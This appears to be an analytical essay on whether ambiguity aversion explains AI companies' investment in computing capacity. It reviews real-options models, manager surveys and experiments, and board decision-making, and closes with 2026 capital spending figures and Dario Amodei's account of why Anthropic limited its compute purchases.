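Slow growth does little harm to a project that lasts five years, but it makes waiting for better conditions seem much less worthwhile. In this example, ambiguity therefore leads a company to invest earlier in any project that lasts less than about 29 years. Chips last far less than that, but buildings and power connections may last longer, which suggests that ambiguity about growth could slow a company's construction while speeding up its chip orders.

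This conclusion holds only if the chips can earn money from demand that already exists and the company is not committed to replacing them when they wear out. A series of replacements is in effect a long-lived project. The model keeps the cost fixed at $100 billion, so it leaves out the gain from waiting for better or cheaper chips.

### Fear of the market and fear of the competitor

All these models leave out competing firms. Hellmann and Thijssen (2016) add a rival in *Fear of the Market or Fear of the Competitor?*, and the worst case is then no longer simply the lowest growth rate.

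Two firms can each enter a market whose demand grows with random shocks. One firm is sure of the growth rate. The other considers a range of rates and judges each choice by its lowest expected payoff over that range (maxmin), as in Nishimura and Ozaki's model. The first firm to enter has the market to itself until demand reaches a set level. The second firm then enters, and the first earns less.

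Slow growth hurts the first mover by keeping its revenue low. Fast growth hurts it by bringing demand sooner to the level at which the rival enters. Hellmann and Thijssen call these two worries fear of the market and fear of the competitor, and calculate which one dominates at each level of demand. If the share of income that the first mover loses to the rival is no more than 1/β, where β is the counterpart of α at the lowest growth rate, slow growth is always the worst case. If the share is larger, the worst case switches to the highest growth rate at some level of demand below the rival's entry point.

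In their numerical examples, the first mover earns 1.8 per unit of demand while it is alone and 1.0 after the rival enters, a 44% loss of income. Each firm pays 100 to enter, the reference growth rate is 4%, and volatility and the discount rate are both 10%. With κ at 0.5, credible growth rates run from −1% to 9%, and 1/β is 16%, well below 44%, so the switch occurs. By their formulas, it happens at a demand level of about 8.4, and the rival enters at 11.1. Between those levels, the first mover's worst case is fast growth, because that would bring the rival in sooner. Once the rival has entered, the worst case is slow growth again.

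An analyst who tested the first mover's position only against weak demand would overvalue it. At a demand level of 10, its future income is worth about 121 at the lowest growth rate but only 109 in the true worst case. For a firm that fears both weak demand and a competitor, the growth rate to worry about depends on whether the firm has already built and how close the rival is to following.

Hellmann and Thijssen find that fear of the competitor gives an ambiguity-averse firm less reason to race to build, because it lowers the value of being first. If the firm could choose its date knowing that no rival would build first, it would use the lowest growth rate with or without this fear.

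Ambiguity can have a large effect on the race. When neither firm faces ambiguity and their costs are equal, each tries to get in just ahead of the other, and the first enters at a demand level of about 4.3. A firm with no fear of being beaten would wait until 6.2. As one firm's ambiguity grows, it becomes more reluctant and the other goes first. Once κ passes about 0.48, the reluctant firm is so slow that its rival can wait until 6.2. With κ at 0.5, the confident firm still goes first even if building costs it up to about 35% more, whereas without ambiguity the firm with lower costs always leads.

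In the published version of the paper, Thijssen and Hellmann (2018) add that a firm's value can rise with ambiguity. Racing can make a firm invest when waiting would be better for both firms, and ambiguity weakens the pressure to race. A firm that faces no ambiguity can also gain when its rival does face it.

These results count against the idea that ambiguity aversion explains a rush to build AI capacity. But in the numerical examples, a firm that hasn't entered earns nothing before or after its rival enters, so it has no existing business to lose. The exposed firm does have business to lose, and under maxmin it built to avoid that loss. Whether ambiguity speeds or slows a race may therefore depend mainly on what happens to companies that never build.

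### When the arrival date is ambiguous

Growth rates describe demand that changes gradually. Transformative AI might instead arrive as a single event at an unknown date, which is commonly modeled with an arrival rate, the chance per year that the event happens if it hasn't yet. Probabilities from 0.05 to 0.40 over four years correspond to arrival rates from about 1.3% to 12.8% a year.

Kroell and Steffensen (2026), in *Optimal portfolio choice under green transition timing risk*, study an investor who is unsure of the arrival rate of a shift to a low-carbon economy, which will raise "green" share prices and lower "brown" ones. The investor has a reference rate but also guards against other rates, with a penalty for departing from the reference, as in robust control. The investor plans as though the shift will come sooner than the reference rate implies if it would hurt the portfolio, and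 generally as though it will come later if it would help.

The main example has a reference rate of 10% a year, a 20% jump in the green share and a 50% fall in the brown one. An investor with little aversion to risk or ambiguity bets heavily on the shift by buying the green share and shorting the brown one. Greater risk aversion shrinks both positions towards zero. Strong ambiguity aversion reverses them, because the investor comes to fear mainly that the shift won't happen.

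The exposed firm under maxmin reasons the same way, fearing late arrival if it builds and early arrival if it waits. The parallel is loose because Kroell and Steffensen's investor can exit a position at any time, while the owner of a data centre can't.

For equipment that sits idle until AI arrives, doubt about the date is especially costly. Suppose an asset costs $10 billion and would be worth $120 billion if AI arrived while it was new. If the asset loses value at a rate d each year and the discount rate is 10%, then at an arrival rate h it is worth

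120 × h/(h + 0.10 + d).

With d at 25% for chips and 2% for land, both are worth far more than they cost at the highest credible rate, 12.8%. At the lowest, 1.3%, the land is worth $11.6 billion and the chips $4.2 billion. A stand-alone maxmin firm that had to decide now would buy the land and refuse the chips. With existing demand, by contrast, ambiguity sped up the purchase of short-lived equipment. The results differ because chips serving today's customers earn from the first day, while chips bought for transformative AI may wear out before it comes.

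A rival's arrival might also be one of several events that suddenly reduce a project's value. In the model of Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues, the value changes gradually but sometimes drops suddenly, and the firm may doubt both the average growth rate and how often the drops occur. With average growth held fixed, the drops act like extra risk and generally lead the firm to wait for a higher project value before investing. Ambiguity aversion tends to make it invest at a lower value. The model includes sudden drops, such as those caused by a market crash or a competitor's new technology, but no sudden gains, so it fits a company that fears being overtaken better than one that hopes for a windfall.

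### Models that keep a single probability

Models with a single probability distribution also produce delay, so delay alone is not evidence of ambiguity. One example is the uncertainty module of GATE (2025), a model of AI automation and economic growth from the research group Epoch AI. The decision maker in it may not know how AI will develop, but assigns definite probabilities to the possibilities. An analyst who fitted such a model to actual investment would infer probabilities even if the investors had not assigned any.

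*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies the single-probability approach to companies that adopt AI in their own operations. Tewari works at a firm that invests in AI. A company can deploy a system now, run a small pilot, or wait and see how good AI becomes. Deployment earns money immediately, but the installed system benefits from only part of later progress in AI. A pilot earns nothing, but the company learns how to use AI, which makes a later deployment more valuable.

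Expecting AI to improve faster can make full deployment now less attractive relative to alternatives such as waiting. Suppose a company will almost certainly want to deploy next period, and a system installed today would capture only 20% of any improvement. News that AI will improve faster then raises the value of waiting more than the value of deploying now. A company that postpones a large commitment may therefore be more optimistic about AI than one that goes ahead.

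In Tewari's model, greater uncertainty about AI progress, with the average unchanged, never lowers the value of a pilot or of waiting, and doesn't change the value of immediate deployment. Ambiguity about the average can have a different effect, because a maxmin firm runs even a small experiment only if it is worthwhile at the least favourable odds the firm considers credible. In one of the numerical cases, AI capability now stands at 1 and the company expects it to reach 1.8. With a system that captures 20% of progress, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and immediate deployment −0.098, so the company runs the pilot. If it also considered an average of 1.4 credible and followed maxmin, the pilot would be worth −0.103 and waiting about zero, so it would do nothing.

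### Keeping to a plan over time

The maxmin player in the three-colour urn could abandon a plan after learning that the ball was not yellow. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency, and it can affect a buildout too. Suppose two advisers both give early arrival a probability of 0.30 and see an even chance that AI companies sharply increase their research spending next year. The first adviser would take an increase as a sign that a breakthrough was near and raise the probability of early arrival to 0.50, but would lower it to 0.10 if spending did not sharply increase. The second would take an increase as a sign that progress was getting harder, and would give 0.10 after an increase and 0.50 without one.

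The stand-alone firm trusts both advisers. They agree on a probability of 0.30, which makes building worth $25 billion, so the firm plans to place its order next year whatever the news. Once the news comes, one adviser says 0.50 and the other says 0.10. The worst case for building is then −$25 billion, so the firm cancels, whichever way the news turns out. It would pay up to $25 billion today to bind itself to the order. A firm with a single probability never has this problem, because its probabilities after each piece of news average out to the one it started with.

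The usual remedy is to require the set of probabilities to be rectangular, which means the firm must be willing to combine any credible odds for next year's news with any credible view of what follows each outcome. A plan's worst-case value today is then the average of its worst-case values after each outcome, weighted by the least favorable credible odds for the news. In the example, the firm would have to consider that early arrival might have a probability of 0.10 both after an increase and without one. Its overall range would run from 0.10 to 0.50, building would be worth −$25 billion from the start, and the firm would never make the plan that it later abandons.

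Nishimura and Ozaki build this property into their model by letting the drift take any value in its range at every moment, regardless of its earlier values. Hellmann and Thijssen also rely on it, because their first mover's worst case combines slow growth early on with fast growth as the rival's entry approaches. The drawback of consistency is that the firm must take seriously some probabilities that none of its advisers holds. Both advisers gave a probability of 0.30, but the firm refuses to build because of one of 0.10 that it put together itself.

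## Evidence that managers perceive ambiguity and avoid it

Theories such as maxmin assume that managers hold a set of probabilities and that they dislike plans whose value depends on which probability is right. Each assumption needs its own evidence, because a manager could put the probability of early arrival between 5% and 40% and then act on the midpoint, as a follower of Savage might. Surveys show that many managers think in ranges. There is less evidence that they avoid ambiguity, and in experiments people often prefer unknown odds when a bet is unlikely to pay off.

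### Managers who answer with a range

Most business surveys ask for a single probability, so they cannot show whether the manager had one in mind. In *Uncertainty is More Than Risk*, Bachmann, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) asked German manufacturing firms at the start of each quarter from 2013 to 2017 how likely their sales were to rise that quarter. Respondents could give one probability, give a lower and an upper bound, or tick "don't know". Most respondents held senior positions, and the person answering for a firm seldom changed.

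The main sample has 4,646 answers from 569 firms. In 18% of the answers, managers were certain whether sales would rise. They gave a single probability in 59% and a range in 23%, so ranges made up 28% of the uncertain answers. Among the 422 firms with at least five uncertain answers, 76% gave a range at least once. The paper gives the average width of a range as both 17 and 20 percentage points, about half the width of the range in the running example.

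Few firms gave a range every time. A firm that gave a range in one quarter had a 45% chance of giving one again in the next, if it was still uncertain. The proportion of ranges rose sharply in 2015, when Greece's debt crisis worsened. In a follow-up survey in 2018, nearly two thirds of firms said they would choose a range when they expected unusual sales, and about half said they would when their business environment had changed a lot. About 40% gave caution as a reason.

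One might suspect that managers who give ranges are simply bad with numbers. The follow-up survey suggests otherwise.

| Planning method | Firms that never gave a range | Firms that gave one in up to a third of uncertain answers | Firms that gave one more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular quantitative planning | 78% | 82% | 82% |
| Statistical analysis is important | 59% | 49% | 64% |
| Scenario analysis is important | 61% | 62% | 67% |

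Firms with more than 250 employees gave ranges in 26% of their uncertain answers, compared with 32% for firms with 50 or fewer. Managers who gave ranges forecast about as well as those who gave single probabilities, but neither group forecast very well. When managers in either group put the chance of a sales increase close to zero, sales still rose more than 40% of the time. Even the upper end of a pessimistic range was usually too low.

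At a 2022 conference, Fuster (2022), in *Discussion of “Uncertainty is More Than Risk”*, argued from Bachmann and colleagues' results that researchers lose little by asking firms for one probability, at least about familiar events. Most answers were single probabilities, and firms' switching between single probabilities and ranges looked fairly random. Fuster proposed testing whether firms that give ranges behave differently from firms that give a single probability equal to the midpoint. If they behave the same, firms may give a range only to express modest confidence in a number they act on anyway. Bachmann and colleagues did not run this test and take no position on how managers make decisions, but they found that firms with the same midpoint made similar sales forecasts whether or not they gave a range.

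### From next quarter's sales to the arrival of AI

Next quarter's sales are among the most familiar business forecasts. Managers have years of past figures, know last quarter's result, and find out within three months whether they were right. They have no past figures for transformative AI, and a company may have to commit money years before it learns the answer. If managers give ranges for sales, they have more reason to give them for AI. Fuster cites a survey of people over 50 in which about half preferred to give a range for their chance of developing dementia. Like transformative AI, dementia is a distant event that each person can observe at most once.

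The German ranges are also wide enough to matter in the running example. Suppose a firm's range for early arrival keeps its midpoint of 0.225 but is only 20 percentage points wide, from 0.125 to 0.325. Under maxmin, both firms make the same choices as with the wider range. Building is worth −$18.75 billion to the stand-alone firm, so it waits, and waiting is worth −$48.75 billion to the exposed firm, so it builds.

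This comparison has limits, because a typical firm in the German survey had about 100 employees and no one studying its main uncertainty full time. Managers at an AI company may have discussed timelines so often that each has settled on a number. Nobody seems to have asked them the question in the form Bachmann and colleagues used.

### What disagreement among experts can show

Surveys about AI timelines have mostly collected exact figures from experts. The answers vary widely, both on Metaculus and in the survey of 2,778 AI researchers, but that does not show that any one expert or company holds a set of probabilities. Suppose ten executives each hold a different single probability of early arrival, from 0.05 to 0.40. Now suppose ten others each consider that whole range credible but, when asked for one number, give the same ten answers as the first group. The survey results would be identical.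 Agreement would not show that each executive holds a single probability either, since ten executives with the same range might all report its midpoint.

The effect of question wording is better evidence about individuals. The 2023 survey of AI researchers asked some respondents when machines would be better and cheaper than people at every task, and others when machines could fully automate every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. Yet the combined estimate for a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The organisers assigned the questions at random, so the 69-year gap must come mainly from the wording. Many respondents who were asked about tasks would evidently have given a much later date if asked about occupations.

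Question wording should not so easily sway people who have a firm probability in mind, so the result suggests that many researchers had no settled estimate before they answered. But people without a settled estimate do not necessarily have a definite range in mind, and some respondents may have seen a real difference between the questions. Researchers also do not decide how much a company spends. A company that knows about the wording effect could still average the two answers, trust its own staff more than the survey, or plan for both dates.

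### Managers and entrepreneurs in experiments

Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag (2014), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Entrepreneurship*, tested for ambiguity aversion in an online experiment with 910 entrepreneurs, 397 managers and 981 other employees in the Netherlands. Participants made ten choices between an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and an urn with an unknown mix. Drawing red from the known urn always paid €300, while the prize for drawing red from the unknown urn rose from €250 to €475 over the ten choices. Only a few randomly chosen participants received their winnings, but participants did not know in advance who would be paid.

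Someone who thought red equally likely in both urns would switch to the unknown urn once it paid more than €300, and so would choose the known urn two or three times. On average, entrepreneurs chose the known urn 5.88 times, managers 5.90 and employees 5.54. If the prizes rose in equal steps, the average manager switched when the unknown urn paid about €400, a third more than the known urn. About 30% of all participants never switched. After Koudstaal and colleagues controlled for education, experience and income, the three groups no longer differed in ambiguity aversion.

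Because the unknown urn paid only for red, the experiment tested just one of Ellsberg's two bets. Some participants may have thought that the unknown urn contained fewer red balls than the known urn. But most had no obvious reason to think so, and the results are good evidence that running a business does not eliminate ambiguity aversion. This counts against the suggestion that experienced decision makers would be the first to stop avoiding ambiguity.

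Entrepreneurs did mind losses less than managers. On average, they weighed a €1 loss as heavily as a €1.11 gain, while managers weighed it as heavily as a €1.18 gain. With these weights, the stand-alone firm's threshold would be 0.217 under an entrepreneur and 0.228 under a manager, so at a probability of 0.225 the entrepreneur would build and the manager would wait. The difference is small, and the experiment measured it with losses of no more than €10. But it shows how a founder could build where a hired executive would not, even if they had the same belief and aversion to ambiguity.

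Entrepreneurs described themselves as much more willing to take risks than managers did, although the two groups behaved alike when they bet at known odds. Koudstaal and colleagues cite similar results from an earlier experiment in China, where entrepreneurs were no more willing than other people to accept ambiguity but were more willing to take risks that involved trusting or competing with others. That may matter for AI companies, which compete with each other and don't know when advanced AI will arrive.

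Few of the Dutch entrepreneurs ran companies that resembled AI companies, and 43 percent had at most one employee. Only 66 of the managers were chief executives, and their ambiguity aversion was similar to that of the other managers.

### When people prefer unknown odds

Koudstaal and colleagues tested a prize that participants had about a one-in-two chance of winning, but a buildout that pays off only if AI arrives early may be much less likely to succeed. In *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015) tested whether attitudes to ambiguity depend on the odds and on the possibility of loss. Their 501 participants, aged about 24 on average, chose between a bag with a known mix of coloured chips and one with an unknown mix. The bags held either two colours, for a one-in-two chance, or ten, for a one-in-ten chance. Participants picked their own winning or losing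 colour before they knew what the task was and could inspect the unknown bag afterwards, so they had little reason to suspect a trick.

| Bet | Share choosing the unknown bag |
|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | 39% |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | 58% |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | 48% |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 63% |
| 50% chance of winning €10, otherwise lose €10 | 34% |
| 90% chance of winning €10, otherwise lose €10 | 58% |
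| 10% chance of winning €10, otherwise lose €10 | 67% |

The first column gives the known odds, which someone indifferent between colours would also assign to the unknown bag. Most people avoided the unknown bag when they had an even chance of winning, as in Ellsberg's example. They favoured it when they would probably lose €10 but might win €10. That bet resembles the stand-alone firm's buildout if early arrival is unlikely.

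A firm with this attitude could build on weaker beliefs than an expected-utility firm. Suppose the stand-alone firm puts the probability of early arrival between 0.05 and 0.25. Building is worth −$37.5 billion at 0.05 and +$12.5 billion at 0.25. An expected-utility firm that used the midpoint, 0.15, would wait. Under alpha-maxmin, a firm that gave at least three quarters of the weight to the top of the range would build. An observer who assumed expected utility would conclude that the firm put the probability at 0.20 or more, and would overestimate how likely the firm thought early arrival was.

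The experiment only modestly supports such a strong preference. In a second task, Kocher and colleagues asked participants what known odds they would accept in place of the unknown bag. For the bet with a 10% chance of winning €10, the median answer was about 12%, and four fifths of participants gave answers consistent with indifference to ambiguity. In every version of the experiment, most participants were close to indifferent.

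The results for unlikely losses matter for the exposed firm, which builds under maxmin because it fears the damage from early arrival. Among participants who faced a 10% chance of losing €20, 63% chose the unknown bag, so most did not show a fear of unknown odds. But among the 25 people in that group whose later answers ruled out indifference, only 28% had chosen the unknown bag. A minority may therefore be cautious in the way the exposed firm needs to be. The participants were playing with money the researchers had given them, so we should be careful about extending either result to a board that could lose $150 billion.

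### Ambiguity and what companies spend

Company accounts reflect decisions with larger stakes than those in laboratory experiments, but researchers who use them have to measure ambiguity without asking anyone about it. Coiculescu, Izhakian and Ravid (2023), in *Innovation Under Ambiguity and Risk*, estimated it from share returns. They measured each company's ambiguity by how much the probabilities of different returns varied, and its risk by how much the returns themselves varied. A share that has always had an equal chance of rising or falling by 10% is risky but not ambiguous by this measure. It would also be ambiguous if the chance of a rise kept shifting between 30% and 70%.

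They treat research as a way of buying an option. In their example, a company can develop a drug that would cost $100 to put into production and be worth either $120 or $80. It produces the drug only if the value is $120, so the option pays $20 or nothing, and at even odds it is worth $10. If the chance of the higher value is equally likely to be 30% or 70%, a company with moderate ambiguity aversion values the option at only $9.20. More risk would raise the option's value, as it did for the option to delay.

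Coiculescu and colleagues controlled for risk and other influences and found that companies with more ambiguous returns spent less on research and produced fewer patents and citations. Companies with riskier returns spent more on research but also produced fewer patents and citations. High-tech companies responded more strongly to ambiguity than other companies did.

This result is harder to apply to AI buildouts. Coiculescu and colleagues chose research spending because they expected ambiguity to matter more for new technology than for expanding existing business. But companies record data centres as capital expenditure, which the main tests leave out. High-tech companies also faced less ambiguity than other companies by the researchers' measure. Their explanation is that high-tech companies mostly grow within businesses they already know, which may not be true of a company building for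 transformative AI.

The theory behind the measure is also disputed. Yehuda Izhakian, who co-wrote the study, had argued that the measure captures ambiguity separately from people's attitudes to it. *Comment on A theoretical foundation of ambiguity measurement* argues that a crucial step in the proof is wrong and that the measure does not represent the preferences it is meant to. If the criticism is right, the statistical link with research spending could still hold, but it would no longer be clear that ambiguity explains it. Even a sound measure based on share prices would reflect the uncertainty of investors, who may know much less than managers about a company's plans.

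Theory does not settle the direction of the effect, either. *Is ambiguity aversion bad for innovation?* (Beauchene, 2019) models two firms that compete in research and then in selling the product. If the outcome in the product market is ambiguous, greater ambiguity aversion makes the firms more likely to invest in research. The result holds when the innovator takes business from its rival, which is close to the exposed firm's reason for building. A study that averages over many companies could miss this effect because it combines companies that lose little by not investing with others that lose much more.

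### No sign of wait-and-see in 2020

Another approach is to ask managers how uncertain they are and what they have done. Lautenbacher (2021), in *Subjective Uncertainty, Expectations, and Firm Behavior*, did this for about 650 German firms at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Each month, managers rated their uncertainty about the next six months on a scale from 0 to 100, and their expectations on a separate scale. In April 2020 they also reported how they had responded to the crisis, and 43% had postponed investment.

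Managers whose uncertainty rose more in March were weakly more likely to postpone, as expected if uncertainty makes firms wait, but this link disappeared when Lautenbacher controlled for expectations. A ten-point fall in expectations was associated with a rise of roughly three to five percentage points in the chance of postponing, depending on the other factors controlled for. Firms that were already more uncertain in February were also more likely to postpone, but this link disappeared when Lautenbacher corrected for errors in the answers.

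Lautenbacher's results suggest that bad news matters more than uncertainty to an ordinary firm in a crisis. If the same is true of AI companies, their spending may depend mainly on how good they expect AI to be, and an observer could largely ignore ambiguity. But Lautenbacher's scale does not distinguish ambiguity from risk. A manager could mark high uncertainty whether they were sure the odds were even or had no idea what the odds were. The test also covers a few weeks in which sales were collapsing, and Lautenbacher cautions that the results may be particular to that downturn. An earlier study of Italian firms, which Lautenbacher cites, found that firms more uncertain about future sales invested less than others with similar expectations.

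None of these studies carries out the test that Fuster proposed, which would require data on both the range of probabilities managers give an event and how much they then invest.

### Whose attitude decides?

Surveys and experiments describe individuals, but a board, a founder and shareholders may all influence an AI buildout. Garlappi, Giammarino and Lazrak (2017), in *Ambiguity and the Corporation*, show that a group can behave as though it held several probabilities even if each member holds only one. They assume that the group averages its members' beliefs with fixed weights.

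Suppose two directors of the stand-alone firm have equal influence. The firm must pay $10 billion now for a site. Next year, after seeing whether AI companies have sharply increased their research spending, it can complete the project for the usual payoffs of +200 and −50, or abandon it for a payoff of zero.

| Belief | Director A | Director B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a sharp increase | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
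| Probability of early arrival after an increase | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.175 |
| Probability of early arrival without one | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.175 |
| Overall probability of early arrival | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both directors put the overall probability at 0.25, so completing the project regardless of the news is worth $12.5 billion to each, or $2.5 billion after paying for the site. But once the news arrives, the average probability will be 0.175 either way, below the threshold of 0.20, and the board will abandon the project. Both directors can foresee this, so they refuse to buy a site that each would have bought alone.

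The problem arises because news changes how much each director's view matters. Before the news, B thinks an increase is unlikely, so B's pessimism about what it would mean has little effect on the average. After an increase, that pessimism counts for half of the average. The company therefore seems unable to keep to a plan, much like the maxmin firm with two advisers, even though both directors have definite probabilities.

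Garlappi, Giammarino and Lazrak (2022) later studied groups that vote instead of averaging. In *Group-Managed Real Options*, they find that such a group invests later than a single decision maker would, and that modeling only its median member cannot reproduce its choices. There is some evidence that real companies behave this way. In *Shareholder-manager disagreement and corporate investment*, Thakor and Whited find that companies invest less when shareholders and managers seem to disagree more.

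A founder with voting control can avoid the board's problem, because either director alone would buy the site and complete the project after news they regard as favourable. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg's shares carry a majority of the votes, so his beliefs and attitudes may explain more of the spending than any average would. Garlappi and colleagues find that something similar happens when group members can trade their stakes. The member who values the project most takes over and invests, sometimes too much. Spending by a company that an optimist has come to control therefore reflects the optimist's beliefs, and an observer who attributes those beliefs to the whole company will overestimate how optimistic it is.

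Outside finance can also resolve the deadlock. Suppose an investor who thinks early arrival is as likely as not agrees to bear $10 billion of the loss on late arrival in return for $11 billion of the gain on early arrival. Completing the project is now worth slightly more than zero at a 0.175 probability of early arrival. The board will go ahead whatever the news, so both directors are willing to buy the site. The buildout then depends partly on the belief of an investor who is twice as optimistic as either director.

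Fulghieri and Dicks show in *Ambiguity, Disagreement, and Allocation of Control in Firms* that ambiguity aversion can itself create disagreement between managers and shareholders, depending on what else the shareholders own. Suppose a manager's wealth is all in the stand-alone firm. If the firm builds, the manager's worst case is late arrival. A shareholder who also owns businesses that early arrival would damage may fear early arrival more, and see the same buildout as insurance against it. Both could accept the range from 0.05 to 0.40 and follow maxmin, yet the manager would vote to wait and the shareholder to build.

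## How AI companies explain the amount of computing capacity they buy

Without a survey of AI companies' boards, the best evidence of how they decide how much computing capacity to buy is what their executives say about it and the contracts they sign. This evidence has four plausible explanations. A company may maximise expected value using a single probability distribution, while counting the cost of bankruptcy. It may be an exposed firm following a robust rule such as maxmin. It may be minimising its largest possible regret. Or it may be optimistic and expect customers to pay for everything it builds.

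### Spending and cash in late 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, by Fitzgerald's count. That was 84% more than a year earlier and brought their total since January to over $515 billion. Three of the four now expect to spend at least $20 billion more this year than they or Fitzgerald forecast in January.

| Expected spending in 2026, $ billions | January | July | October |
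|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 175 | 170 |

Microsoft lowered its figure in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, so the cut is not evidence that it wanted less capacity. Amazon and Alphabet expect to spend more in 2027.

The spending now takes up most of the cash these companies generate. Their combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) was $62 billion over the latest twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's shortfall was $9.1 billion, partly because of a European fine and a build-up of inventory. Alphabet has also borrowed, and Shontell (2026), in *Alphabet’s chief investment officer responds to Jefferies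 warning*, puts its long-term debt in June at about $98 billion, more than four times the level a year before.

Contracts for future years are larger still. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Anthropic, the much younger developer of the Claude models, reported commitments of $895.4 billion in November. As with a finished data centre, the buyer often has to pay for these contracts whether or not demand appears.

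### Why Anthropic would not buy a trillion dollars of compute

In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why the company was not buying more computing power. Amodei expected a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning a great many AI systems, each at least as capable as a Nobel Prize winner. He put the odds of this at about even within one to three years, and at 90% or more within ten. Patel thought that anyone who believed this should want the biggest data centre they could get.

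Amodei used Anthropic's growth to illustrate the risk of buying too much compute. The company's revenue had grown about tenfold a year and was running at roughly $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. Two more years at that rate would take it to $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so to serve that demand a company would have to commit early to $1 trillion of compute a year, or $5 trillion over five years. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

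The table gives Amodei's two cases and works out the two other errors he mentioned, slower growth and growth that comes a year late.

| Revenue growth in 2026 and 2027 | Yearly revenue at the end of 2027 | Shortfall against $1 trillion of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold each year | $1,000 billion | none |
| About 8.9-fold each year | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| Fivefold each year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
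| Tenfold, but a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

These shortfalls cover one year of a five-year commitment and leave out salaries and every other cost. Overestimating growth by about a tenth each year would be enough to ruin the company.

A firm with a definite probability for early arrival would also turn down a purchase like this. Suppose a loss of $50 billion would bankrupt the stand-alone firm, which has an existing business worth $300 billion. If it builds and arrival is late, its owners lose the full $300 billion. The probability of early arrival needed to justify building rises from 50/250, or 0.20, to 300/500, or 0.60, so a firm that is sure the probability is 0.50 refuses the full project. Building half risks only $25 billion, which the firm would survive, and has an expected profit of $37.5 billion, so the firm buys much less than it could even though it faces no ambiguity.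 Amodei described Anthropic's position similarly, saying it could support hundreds of billions of dollars of compute but not trillions.

Even without the risk of bankruptcy, the profit margins in Amodei's illustration justify some caution about buying compute. In his example, $100 billion of compute earns a profit of $50 billion if demand is as expected. Each dollar spent on compute therefore earns 50 cents if customers want that compute and loses a dollar if it brings in no revenue. By the threshold rule, the last dollar is worth spending only if the chance that customers will want the compute it buys is at least 1/1.5, or two thirds.

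Amodei was fairly confident that the technology would arrive within a few years. His main doubt was how long it would then take to earn trillions of dollars. He thought it might take one or two years, or at a stretch five, although he was sceptical of that. AI might quickly invent a cure for a disease, for example, but a company would still have to test the drug, get it approved and manufacture it. Large businesses also put new software through legal and security checks before using it. With a five-year delay, the buyer could spend the whole $5 trillion before the expected revenue arrived.

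Patel replied that real geniuses would be worth having even if banks and drug companies were slow to hire them, because they could start their own companies or do AI research. Amodei thought research offered diminishing returns once a company was spending $50 billion a year on it. Patel also argued that a company would gain from buying $1 trillion of compute if its competitor was doing so. Amodei accepted there would be some gain, but thought the competitor might go bankrupt first.

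Patel thought this caution suited someone who believed trillions in revenue were ten years away. Amodei disagreed, saying he expected them before 2030. He pointed out that the whole industry was building 10–15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and roughly tripling that each year, which would give about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10–15 billion per gigawatt a year, that capacity would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year. An industry can therefore spend as much as Patel thought the technology justified, even though no single company in it is willing to take that risk.

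Patel's objection shows that Amodei's odds on the technology cannot by themselves explain how much Anthropic bought. But Patel also assumes that a company could keep paying its bills until the geniuses' work brought in money, which lenders might make possible. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) argues from Anthropic's buildout that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute. Easy borrowing would help a company survive a longer delay in revenue, but would leave it with more debt if the revenue never came.

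### How Anthropic's forecast turned out

According to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026), Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. The third-quarter figure is equivalent to $68 billion a year. A company growing steadily at tenfold a year from a yearly rate of $10 billion in January would have reached only about $42 billion by mid-August, so demand was ahead of the path that Amodei had thought too risky to plan for. But revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters, equivalent to about 4.6-fold a year, which is slightly below the fivefold growth that Amodei said would bankrupt a company that had planned on tenfold.

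Anthropic ran short of computing capacity because it had bought cautiously. In the third quarter, it bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, write that the company buys short-term compute when demand exceeds its contracts, and that it costs more than long-term capacity. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the expense helped turn a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million. The shortage also affected customers. Nick Patience cites a November survey in which 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the past 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini.

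Amodei said in February that Anthropic accepted some risk of being unable to serve all its customers. When it did run short of compute, the company lost some money and frustrated many of its users, but it stayed in business. If it had bought $1 trillion of compute a year and fallen short on revenue, it might have gone out of business. The year's events fit his claim that buying too much is the more dangerous mistake, though they can't show that he chose the right amount.

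Anthropic was not cautious by ordinary standards. Josh You finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and that this spending has grown faster than OpenAI's, which roughly triples each year. Anthropic also signed large contracts soon after the interview. *Meet the father of Claude*, from inter.capital, lists a promise in April to spend over $100 billion with Amazon over ten years, and an agreement with SpaceX, disclosed in May, for $1.25 billion a month.

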